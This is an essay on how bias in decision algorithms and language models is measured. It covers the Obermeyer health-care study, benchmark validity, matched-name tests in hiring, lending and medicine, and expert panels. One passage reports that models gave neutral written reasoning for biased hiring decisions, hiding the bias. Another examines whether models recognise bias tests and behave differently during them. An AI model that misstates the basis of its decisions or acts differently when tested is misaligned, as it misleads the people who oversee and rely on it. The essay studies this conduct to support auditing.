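Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. In a 2019 *Science* paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. Unusually for outsiders, they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was trained to predict and data on the patients' later health.

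The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to score them for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

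At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3 per cent. Clinical and laboratory measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The gap arose because the algorithm predicted medical costs, which its makers used as a proxy for need. Care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including distrust of the health system, the way doctors treat Black patients, and poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance. Whatever the reasons, an algorithm that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

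The researchers then simulated an algorithm without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and white patients at that cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected for extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

People often quote that figure, but it is not what a better algorithm would achieve. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was trying to predict, which no algorithm could know in advance. A more realistic estimate comes from three new algorithms that the researchers trained in the same way on different outcomes:

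| Outcome the algorithm predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the outcome the algorithm predicted nearly doubled the Black share, and the algorithm still identified many of the expensive patients. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. The patients who enrolled were 19.2 per cent Black. That figure would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and chance could easily explain the gap.

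The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess to 7,758.

The study covers only insured patients at one hospital, and a count of diagnoses is an imperfect measure of need. If Black patients see doctors less often, their records may miss some illnesses, and the true gap may be larger. The study also did not test the hospital's assumption that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme.

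### The tests it could have passed

The algorithm never received patients' race, so an assessor would have found nothing by looking for race among the inputs or by running a matched test that changed only a patient's recorded race.

The four-fifths rule would not have detected the harm to Black patients. They made up 11.9 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those above the cut-off. The ratio of the Black selection rate to the white one is therefore (17.7 ÷ 11.9) ÷ (82.3 ÷ 88.1), or about 1.6, so on selection rates alone the algorithm seems to favour Black patients.

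The algorithm was also well calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score had about the same costs. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. A more general accuracy check would probably have compared predictions with costs too, as the Society of Actuaries did when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind.

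The problem becomes visible when someone checks whether Black and white patients with the same score are equally ill. The manufacturer could evidently have checked this earlier, since it later did so with its own data. But someone first had to notice that "high risk" meant high medical costs, and that those costs might differ between equally ill people.

### The case for measurement theory

Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms in research on fairness come from such mismatches between a construct and the way a system measures it. They want developers to look for them using seven kinds of validity. They apply several to the health-care algorithm, and the study's data are enough to fill in the others:

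| Kind of validity | Question | The health-care algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Yes, because sicker people generally cost more |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | No, because cost also depends on access to care |
| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same thing? | Only partly: scores rise with illness, but differently for each group |
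| Discriminant | Does it pick up something it shouldn't? | Yes, access to care, which differs by race |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it did not use? | Not equally: the same score goes with worse health in Black patients |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers already know? | Poorly: Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses but barely higher average scores |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Healthier white patients get places ahead of sicker Black patients |

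Jacobs and Wallach find it suspicious that only 18 per cent of the selected patients were Black. That figure alone is weak evidence, because it is well above the Black share of the sample. Comparing how ill patients with equal scores were gives much better evidence.

Jacobs and Wallach also treat fairness as a construct whose meaning people dispute. In the argument over Northpointe's reoffending software, ProPublica wanted equal error rates for Black and white defendants, while Northpointe wanted a high score to mean the same thing for both groups. Jacobs and Wallach see this as a disagreement about values that the mathematics makes harder for defendants and other affected people to join. The software also defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so it counted false arrests as reoffending and left out crimes that led to no arrest. If the police arrest one group more readily,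 neither side's metric corrects for that.

The argument is persuasive, and the health-care case supports it strongly. But measurement theory has no rule for when a team has checked enough. Jacobs and Wallach call validity a matter of degree, and Wallach and colleagues admit that deciding what is "sufficiently valid" is one of the trickiest parts. They ask for stronger evidence where the stakes are higher, which is sensible but leaves a company that wants to launch plenty of room to decide that its evidence is sufficient.

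### Bias benchmarks for language models

Wallach and colleagues extend the argument to generative AI and call its evaluation a social-science measurement problem. Developers usually test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (November 2026) still uses three of the best-known benchmarks. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet test whether a model assigns a higher probability to stereotypical wording than to an alternative. For example, the stereotypical sentence might describe people in trailer parks as alcoholics, while the alternative describes people in mansions that way. BBQ asks multiple-choice questions about short scenarios. If Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong, the correct answer is that it can't be determined.

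Wallach and colleagues criticise the benchmarks CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet for going straight from a loose definition of a stereotype to a measurement instrument. The crowdworkers who helped create the benchmarks had to rely on their own ideas of a stereotype, and could disagree, for instance, about whether a true generalisation counts as one.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether such benchmarks are valid, comparing how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other, but the bias benchmarks often agreed weakly or not at all. A model's rank for gender bias on one benchmark was closer to its rank for racial bias on the same benchmark than to its rank for gender bias on another.

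The result for BBQ matters most because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. A model may answer "John" because it associates men with strength, or because it reasons badly. A developer could raise a model's accuracy by improving its reading, without changing any stereotype. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers report it less often.

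Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise a model's rank on many benchmarks at once, and that bias may be several different things. If so, weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't mean they are bad, but one number in a model card can't represent every kind of bias.

IBM researchers found similar disagreement on a small scale. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, ranked five models by BBQ accuracy, by a language model's ratings of their answers, and by how positive their answers were about different groups. For bias about nationality, one small Llama model came last on BBQ, second on the ratings and third on positivity. One of the five models also gave the ratings, so it graded its own answers. The researchers recommend comparing models by rank rather than by absolute score, which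 may help a company choose among them, but the least biased of five models could still be too biased to screen CVs.

A benchmark could still be useful if it predicted how a model behaves in real use. *Bias in Language Models* (2024), by Lum, Anthis and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, tested this for gender and occupation. It compared three benchmark-style tests with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. Of three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three benchmark-style tests, but on only two of nine measurements from the realistic tasks. Picking a model at random would find the least biased one three times out of nine on average. Results on the realistic tasks hardly agreed with one another either, so a retail chain couldn't conclude much about a model's bias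 on CVs from a good result on stories.

The study covers only seven models, all now old, and one kind of bias, but other work suggests the same conclusion. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison of hundreds of models that found no reliable link between bias in a model's internal associations and bias in its applications.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism and racism in people. The models' answers were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the questions, but much less so when they reversed the order of the options. The researchers then had the models write reference letters for men and women and recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users. Models that gave less sexist or racist answers did not show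 less bias in these tasks, and on some comparisons they showed more. Perhaps developers have trained models to reject openly offensive statements without changing much else. The tasks are also imperfect tests, since the researchers judged the letters by counting stereotyped words, but a letter is much closer to a possible harm than a questionnaire.

These findings weaken Google's evidence about Gemma, which rested on BBQ and WinoBias. Lum and colleagues built one of their benchmark-style tests from WinoBias sentences. Even if Google published its thresholds, a pass would be weak evidence of how the model treats people in use.

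### Objectives chosen before the assessment

A more basic objection is that an assessment often begins after executives have chosen the system's objective. Assessors then check whether the system meets that objective accurately and evenly, and their approval can make an unfair policy look sound. If assessors had accepted that the health-care algorithm should predict cost, they could have approved it on good evidence that it did so accurately and evenly.

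Obermeyer and colleagues consider the manufacturer's choice to predict cost reasonable in one respect, because the programmes were partly meant to save money. If the health systems wanted to find the sickest patients, cost was a poor measure, and a check of construct validity would reveal that. But cost was a good measure if they wanted to find the most expensive patients, and then the problem was the objective itself. Even for saving money, total cost was a doubtful choice, since the programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies. Predicting avoidable cost would have suited that purpose better and selected more Black patients.

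Better measurement doesn't always expose a bad objective. Suppose the retail chain retrains its screener to predict who will stay for two years and never ask to change a shift. The predictions could be accurate, and equally so for men and women, while the screener rejects most applicants who look after children. Jacobs and Wallach's consequential validity would cover this, because assessing it includes asking what kind of world a measure helps to create. But an assessor who can't change the objective can do little with the answer.

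The objection is decisive against an assessment that takes the objective as given. It is weaker against assessment in general, because Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm already in use across the country and still got the manufacturer to try a different target, although that took outside researchers with rare access and a cooperative company. It would be safer to question the objective before anyone collects training data, and to give the assessors' findings to someone who can change the objective. BSA's checklist starts with the system's purpose, but a team can record a purpose without asking who might be harmed by it.

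### Whether a flawed measure is better than none

Engineers can reply that an imperfect test they can repeat is better than no test. Wallach and colleagues respond to a similar argument, that current evaluations are flawed but "kind of work", by saying that this is no longer good enough as AI spreads into more settings. That doesn't fully answer the engineers, because a team with a deadline may have to choose between a flawed benchmark and nothing. Wallach and colleagues propose a method, but their paper includes no trial showing that teams who use it make better decisions.

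The engineers are partly right. A benchmark costs little to run, and a team that runs the same one on every version of a model will notice a sudden change and can investigate it, even if the team isn't sure what the benchmark measures. Selection rates are imperfect too, but they at least measure something that happens to applicants.

The reply fails when a company treats the score as proof that a system is fair. *BiAxisBias* (2026) points out that construct validity depends on how people interpret a score as well as on whether they can repeat it. The health-care algorithm predicted cost consistently and accurately, but hospitals that trusted its predictions passed over sicker patients. A flawed measure can be worse than none. If the negative correlations that Jung and colleagues found hold more widely, a company that chose its model by questionnaire would tend to pick a more biased one than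 if it had chosen at random.

Checking a measure doesn't always take a great deal of work. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing on specialised chips, and they released the results so that the developer of a new benchmark can compare it with existing ones with little extra work. The retail chain could start with a simpler check by asking supervisors who haven't seen the scores to rate the people it hired, then testing whether men and women with equal scores do the job equally well. Unlike the managers' old hiring decisions, even imperfect ratings would be evidence about work in the shops.

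## Experiments that change only a person's group

A team without job-performance ratings can still use a matched test to find out whether its screener reacts to signs of an applicant's sex or race. The test avoids two of the biggest difficulties in comparing outcomes between groups. The team doesn't have to judge who is qualified, because the paired CVs differ only in the name, and it doesn't need to know the sex or race of real applicants, because the testers choose the names.

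### The experiment on employers

Researchers in the United States used to send pairs of trained testers, one white and one Black or Hispanic, to job interviews. Critics objected that no two people are alike, and that testers who know the purpose of a study may behave differently because of it. Written applications avoid both problems, and researchers in Britain had used them since about 1970. The model for most later work is an American experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*

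Bertrand and Mullainathan started with CVs that real people had posted online, swapped the schools and employers between Boston and Chicago, and sorted the results into stronger and weaker. To choose first names, they searched Massachusetts birth records for names far more common among babies of one race. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people didn't recognise them as Black names.

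In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with 4,870 fictitious CVs. Most employers received four, two strong and two weak, and one of each pair carried a Black-sounding name that the researchers had assigned at random. The researchers then counted how many CVs led to a call or email about an interview:

| | White-sounding names | Black-sounding names |
|---|---|---|
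| All CVs | 9.65% | 6.45% |
| Stronger CVs | 10.79% | 6.70% |
| Weaker CVs | 8.50% | 6.19% |

The 3.2-percentage-point gap equaled the effect of about eight extra years of experience. A stronger CV also helped white applicants much more than Black applicants.

About 88 per cent of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly because they called none of the applicants, while 8.4 per cent favoured white names and 3.5 per cent favoured Black names. The bias was visible only across many decisions, as it is in most language models.

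### From employers to models

IBM researchers adapted the idea to models that make decisions from tables of data. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues, 2018) defines discrimination as different decisions for two people who differ only in a protected characteristic. Testing every possible person would take too long, so the researchers' software searches for the pairs most likely to expose a difference. It produced about 3.7 times as many successful test cases as the best earlier method. The search can show that a model discriminates, but not how often it does so among ordinary applicants.

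For text, engineers swap words. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, most of them at Google, studied a model that rates how toxic an online comment is. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98 per cent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 per cent. Their measure is the average size of the change in score when one identity word replaces another:

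gap for a comment x = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all its altered versions x′

Here f is the model's score. The vertical bars remove the sign, so the measure detects a change but doesn't show which group it disadvantages.

Some swaps ought to change the score. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a model that treated them alike would protect gay people less well. Garg and colleagues therefore focused on comments that human raters had labeled non-toxic, where they expected fewer such cases.

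Testers can also change the way a person writes. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compared texts in African American English with texts in standard American English that had the same meaning. Models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English, although the prompts never mentioned race.

### One test, step by step

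Suppose the retail chain wants to know whether the general-purpose model that now screens its CVs favours white applicants. The team takes past CVs for jobs the chain fills, removes the names and other identifying details, and uses the same prompt as the chain's recruiters. It includes plenty of CVs near the cut-off, since a very weak candidate will be rejected under any name.

A careless detail in the case descriptions can make this kind of experiment useless. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked models to rate the pain of patients who differed only in race and sex. In a pilot, the descriptions included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. Race could hardly have affected those models' ratings, so the researchers removed the patient's rating from the descriptions.

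The team then needs several names for each group. Young and Matthews used two per group in one part of their study, and Google's Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's. Nearly all of the gap came from the name Greg Baker. Other patients scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker on a ten-point scale, but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported the effect of one name as a finding about white men.

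A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently the second time. One model in the pain study, Ministral 3 14B, changed its rating in 35 per cent of pairs when nothing in the prompt had changed. The chain should therefore run some CVs repeatedly under the same name to measure this "noise floor". If changing the name alters 12 per cent of decisions and rerunning the same CV alters 11 per cent, the name has had little effect. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but some models still vary, and the chain needs to test the settings it really uses.

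The team estimates the effect on yes-or-no decisions by counting the pairs in which the two names got different answers. If b is the number of pairs where only the white name passed, c is the number where only the Black name passed, and n is the total number of pairs, the gap is (b − c) ÷ n.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 decide whether fictitious applicants for real entry-level jobs should get a phone interview. Out of 24,024 pairs, it selected only the applicant with a white name in 953 (b) and only the other applicant in 443 (c). The gap was therefore 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. McNemar's test, a standard check, divides (|b − c| − 1)² by b + c, which gives about 186 here. If the names made no difference, a result above 3.84 would arise less than 5 per cent of the time.

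The same quantities determine how large a test must be. Rearranging a formula that Young and Matthews use gives a rough guide for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap:

pairs needed ≈ 7.84 × D ÷ g²

The number of pairs needed depends on D, the share of pairs with different decisions, and g, the smallest gap worth detecting. For GPT-3.5, D was 5.8 per cent, so detecting a two-point gap would take about 1,140 pairs and a one-point gap about 4,550. If a less stable model gave different decisions in 20 per cent of pairs, detecting a two-point gap would take about 3,900 pairs.

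The formula assumes independent pairs, so the team can't reach these totals by running ten CVs hundreds of times. Those repeats would reveal little about other applicants. The chain would do better with 1,000 CVs run a few times each. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, ran every prompt 25 times but had only 19 clinical cases. Young and Matthews average the repeats for each case before comparing groups. They also note that with six cases, even a perfectly consistent result has a 3 per cent probability of arising by chance, which is too high when a study makes seven comparisons.

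### Recent results in hiring, lending and medicine

Of the 14 models Gao and colleagues tested, only GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names. Its gap was larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters reported in 2022 after sending about 83,000 applications to large US companies. Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, one by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues think developers' later efforts to train prejudice out of models may have overcorrected, but they didn't test this. They rightly treat a gap in either direction as unfair.

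In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries. The average estimate was between 0.98 and 2.82 per cent higher for the male versions, whichever model they used and whether it played an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert.

For *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), Cook and Kazinnik asked five open models from 2024 what interest rate to offer 197 simulated mortgage applicants. The table shows how much higher the rates the models offered were for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). In the last column, the application named a university instead of a race, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, which has very few Black students.

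| Model | Race and credit score only | Race and full finances | University and full finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

Command R offered Black applicants much cheaper loans when it was given only their credit score, and more expensive ones when it was given more information. An assessor who ran only the first test would have reported a bias in the wrong direction. Brigham Young is also a Mormon university, so the last column may partly reflect religion.

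Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes a 2025 study that tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also recommended mental-health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other patients.

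Young and Matthews, by contrast, tested 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of their 1,386 comparisons by race and sex remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Six remained significant under a weaker correction within one model, and all six favoured Black patients. On the 50 cases written by clinicians, no gap in pain ratings exceeded 0.17 points out of ten. The opioid results were less precise and, for some models, can't rule out gaps of around 16 percentage points. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the clearest effects in the first concerned income and sexuality, which the second didn't test.

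### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how prompts signal a person's group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), researchers asked models to guess a user's race from prompts that signalled the user was Black. GPT-5.2 guessed correctly for 9.7 per cent of prompts in dialect and 8.6 to 35.6 per cent of prompts with names. If a model doesn't connect a name with a race, equal treatment of two names is poor evidence of how it treats people whose race it does detect.

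The rest of the prompt can also affect how much bias a test finds. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias in simple hiring tests when the prompt warned against discrimination. When they then added a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning gave neutral explanations for these decisions, so a recruiter who read it would not have noticed the bias.

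The type of answer requested also affects the result. In Cook and Kazinnik's simplest test, Mistral's model charged Black applicants with low credit scores more than white ones, yet it also reported more confidence in approving their loans. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) compared ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction, although there were hints of slightly higher ratings for Black names. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any name did. A tester who always listed the white candidate first could easily mistake this effect for racial bias.

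With so many influences, the chain can't safely choose a model based on someone else's results. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten bias tests to ten models and found that the tests generally disagreed about which models were more biased.

### What a changed name can establish

If the team assigns names to CVs at random and allows for noise, the difference in results must come from the name. This is stronger evidence of a cause than any comparison of real applicants provides. But a name can signal education, income and citizenship as well as race. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents' decisions, acknowledges that its Hispanic names do not isolate race.

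Bertrand and Mullainathan considered whether employers were responding to the social class a name suggests rather than to race. They looked up the education of mothers who had given their babies each first name and found that it had little relationship to the callback rate. Testers of language models can examine the same question by including names that suggest a poor white background. The distinction matters to the engineer who has to repair the screener, but it may not matter much to the rejected applicant, since a screener that marks down names it associates with poverty is also unfair.

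Kohler-Hausmann raises a deeper objection, arguing that race is a social construct and that nobody can change it while holding the rest of a person's life fixed. Garg and colleagues reply that they change words in a text, not anyone's identity. This is a good defence of the experiment, but it limits the conclusion to how a model responds to those words.

Real CVs also differ in more than the name. Keita and colleagues gave their female versions words such as "empathetic" and their male versions words such as "decisive", to reflect how people often describe women and men. They then used 300 CVs to measure the effect of this wording separately from that of the name, title and pronouns in four of the models. A male name, title and pronouns raised the salary in four of eight combinations of model and recruiter role. Masculine wording raised it in all eight, so a test that swapped only names would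 have missed much of the gap.

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) instead matches each woman in the data with a similar, realistic man, who may also have a shorter career gap. It then collects the pairs that the model treats differently and ranks the features most associated with the difference. This could expose the screener's penalty for career gaps. But because the two people may differ in more than sex, somebody has to decide whether the career gap is a fair reason for the result.

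Another worry is that models recognise the test and behave well only during it. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four copies of one application under names that suggested different races. The models ranked all four equal every time, and when the researchers asked what the request was for, 89 per cent of the answers described a test of bias or fairness. But the same thing happened when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Identical applications should be ranked equal, so the result doesn't show that the models were hiding a preference.

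In the researchers' disguised version, the four applications differ in quality, and each race appears equally often at every level of quality and in every position. Only 2 per cent of the models' unprompted answers now mentioned bias or fairness, and there was still no clear racial preference. To check their method, the researchers also added an artificial gap of 0.50 to some of the rankings. The method recovered a gap of 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish an added gap of 0.10 from zero. Any team that reports "no bias found" should include a check like this, because a test that is too small can miss real bias.

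Even a perfect matched test misses harm that doesn't depend on the signal, such as low scores for everyone who trained abroad or the health-care algorithm's underestimate of Black patients' needs. A model can also treat every group equally badly. For the same white male patients in the pain study, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6 per cent of its responses and another in 93 per cent, so at least one of them must be wrong.

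### Matched tests at IBM and Google

IBM includes a form of matched test in its commercial software. *Calculating fairness* describes a monitor that examines a working model's recent decisions every hour. The monitor copies each person's record, switching the sex from female to male or the reverse and leaving everything else unchanged. The model scores the copies, and the monitor adds them to the original records before comparing the groups.

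Adding a copy of each record with the sex changed can hide a gap between real applicants. In the earlier example, 100 of 200 men and 42 of 100 women passed the screen. If the screener ignored the sex field but produced that gap by penalizing career breaks, it would pass 142 of the 300 records in each enlarged group. The pass rates would be equal, although real women would still pass less often than real men. A customer therefore needs to see the original selection rates too. Lever's daily check can also miss this kind of gap.

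IBM's *Reviewing debiased transactions* adds that the software can correct bias in real time as well as reveal it. In hiring, such a correction could itself be disparate treatment.

Google has published less about its own use of the method since the work on toxic comments. Ricco and Prabhu (2023), who led a Google team on fairness in systems that process images and video, list "counterfactual testing" among the tools they help other teams adopt. They want generative models to respond consistently when only the group in a prompt changes, but they give no results. Google's 2026 progress report contains none either.

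Outside researchers have filled some of the gap for Google. In Gao and colleagues' hiring test, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear preference between men and women. It favored Black names by 0.37 points, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction. None of the 14 models in that test or the 17 in the pain study came from IBM, so a retail chain that built its screener on IBM's Granite would find no results for Granite in either study.

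## Interviews, fieldwork and panels of outside experts

A matched test can detect only the effects of the differences that testers put into it. Selection rates and benchmarks have a similar limit, because someone has to define a harm before a team can measure it. Teams can use interviews, workshops and expert panels to find harms that nobody has yet defined a way to measure.

Kwanele, a South African nonprofit, built a chatbot called Zuzi on OpenAI's GPT-4 to help survivors of gender-based violence get legal help. In workshops about Zuzi, 27 participants, including survivors, social workers and police officers, raised problems that an engineer's test of its legal accuracy would miss. According to Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025), they warned that an abuser could monitor a survivor's phone or notice that she was using it more. They found the stock advice to "talk to someone you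 trust" condescending, since a survivor may have no such person. Zuzi also told users not to share personal details and then asked for their location. It struggled with local slang and some languages, so it would probably serve some groups of survivors worse than others.

### From an interview to a test

To learn how its CV screener affects applicants, the retail chain could commission a researcher to hold semi-structured interviews with some of them. She might ask each applicant to go through their last application step by step, including anything they left out and why. Asking whether the screener discriminated against them would be less useful, because applicants have no way of knowing.

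An interviewer looking for uncommon problems shouldn't choose applicants at random. If a problem affects 5 per cent of all applicants, ten random interviews have only a 40 per cent chance of including anyone who has experienced it. If it affects 30 per cent of applicants who have cared for children or parents, ten interviews with these carers have a 97 per cent chance. Researchers call this deliberate choice purposive sampling. The interviewer can't use it to estimate how common the problem is among all applicants, even if six of the ten carers mention it.

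The researcher could also do fieldwork by sitting with the recruiters for a week, because people don't always do what they say. A recruiter may believe that she reads every CV the model passes to her, while the researcher sees her skim those with lower scores.

A workshop is quicker than a series of interviews, and participants can try the system together, but some people say less in front of others. The facilitators of the Zuzi workshops dealt with this by inventing a survivor called T. Participants imagined what T might ask, what a good answer would be and what could go wrong, so nobody had to describe her own abuse. In a second two-hour session, participants wrote their own characters and prompts and tried them on Zuzi.

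Afterwards the researcher transcribes the recordings and codes them, which means labelling each passage by its subject. Some codes come from a list she made in advance, and others from things she didn't expect to hear. To check that the coding doesn't depend on one person's reading, a second researcher can code the same passages separately. Suppose each of them searches 100 passages for mentions of career gaps. Both find one in ten of the passages, neither finds one in 80, and they disagree about the other ten, five in each direction. They agree 90 per cent of the time, but each marked only 15 passages, so chance alone would produce 74.5 per cent agreement (0.15² + 0.85²). A standard measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

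kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is about 0.61, which indicates weaker agreement than the 90 per cent figure does. The researchers would discuss the ten disputed passages and define the code more precisely.

The findings then have to reach the engineers in a form they can use. With invented testimony, the result might look like this:

| What the researcher hears or sees | Code | What the team could do |
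|---|---|---|
| An applicant left out several short jobs because the form demanded exact dates | Missing informal work | Add test CVs with and without short jobs |
| A store manager marked people "not hired" when they had turned the job down | Label with two meanings | Separate "rejected" from "declined the offer" and retrain |
| A recruiter skims CVs with lower scores | Deference to the score | Hide the score until she has recorded her own opinion |
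| A woman stopped applying because she assumed a machine would reject her | Deterrence | Tell applicants how to ask for a human review |

The store manager's label is the most valuable of these discoveries. If more women than men turned jobs down because of the shift times, the model would learn to mark women down, and an engineer looking at the data would see only rejections. The woman who stopped applying matters because she doesn't appear in the data at all.

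### Google's roundtable of outside experts

Google has taken advice from a standing panel, the Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR), since 2019. The Impact Lab worked with this panel. *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)* (Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues, 2023) looks back on the panel's first four years. Nine of its 17 authors worked at Google Research and the rest at outside organisations, so the paper is largely a self-evaluation.

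The panel's first members included professors of law and education, and research directors at organisations concerned with criminal justice, health and economic development. Google wanted people who worked from evidence and who together covered many subjects. It pays members for their time, at rates that Smith-Loud and colleagues say are fair and kept in line with the market, though they give no amounts. The panel met quarterly during an early year-long partnership. Smith-Loud and colleagues describe its later meetings as monthly in one passage and bi-monthly in another.

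At first the members and Google's researchers discussed general subjects such as racial equity in big data and frameworks for assessing risk, but both sides became more interested in particular products. A product team now typically comes to the Google staff who run EARR with a question, such as which harms to fix first. The staff help the team prepare a presentation and discussion questions. The team shows the members how the product works and which failures it already knows about, and the members suggest others. Afterwards the staff share their notes and often meet the team again, sometimes to build a set of test prompts meant to make the model fail. Other outputs include a worksheet on equitable research and changes to what a product tells its users or to a team's fairness strategy.

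Some teams wanted the panel to approve their methods of estimating people's demographic characteristics, which they needed to compare results between groups. The members answered that the deeper problem, which more accurate estimates would not solve, was whether people could trust a big technology company with such data, given how others had misused it. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress Update* (2020) had described a similar dilemma about how to collect less personal data while making sure that products don't treat particular groups unfairly.

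Another team wanted to measure whether a new feature would produce the same output for every group. The members asked the team to consider why people who used the feature in the same way might still get different results. A third team, which was building a text-to-image model, brought a list of possible harms and asked whether it had judged their severity correctly. Before answering, the members explained the harm that marginalised groups already suffered in areas such as health care, employment and policing.

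These are sensible answers, and an engineer working alone might not have thought of them. But Smith-Loud and colleagues don't name the products or report what the three teams changed. EARR has no veto and no formal place in Google's AI governance, although reviewers sometimes refer product teams to it. Smith-Loud and colleagues acknowledge that they began with "ill-defined" expectations of what the panel would produce. They chose long relationships over deliverables and deadlines because they thought people would learn more from each other. This is plausible because a member who has followed a company for four years can ask better questions than someone who visits once.

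They also count the members' growing trust in the company as a benefit, and hope members will pass it on to their communities. This is a worrying goal for a panel that is supposed to find faults. The trust is deserved only if the products improve, and nobody has published a measurement of whether they do.

### Rules for recognising celebrities

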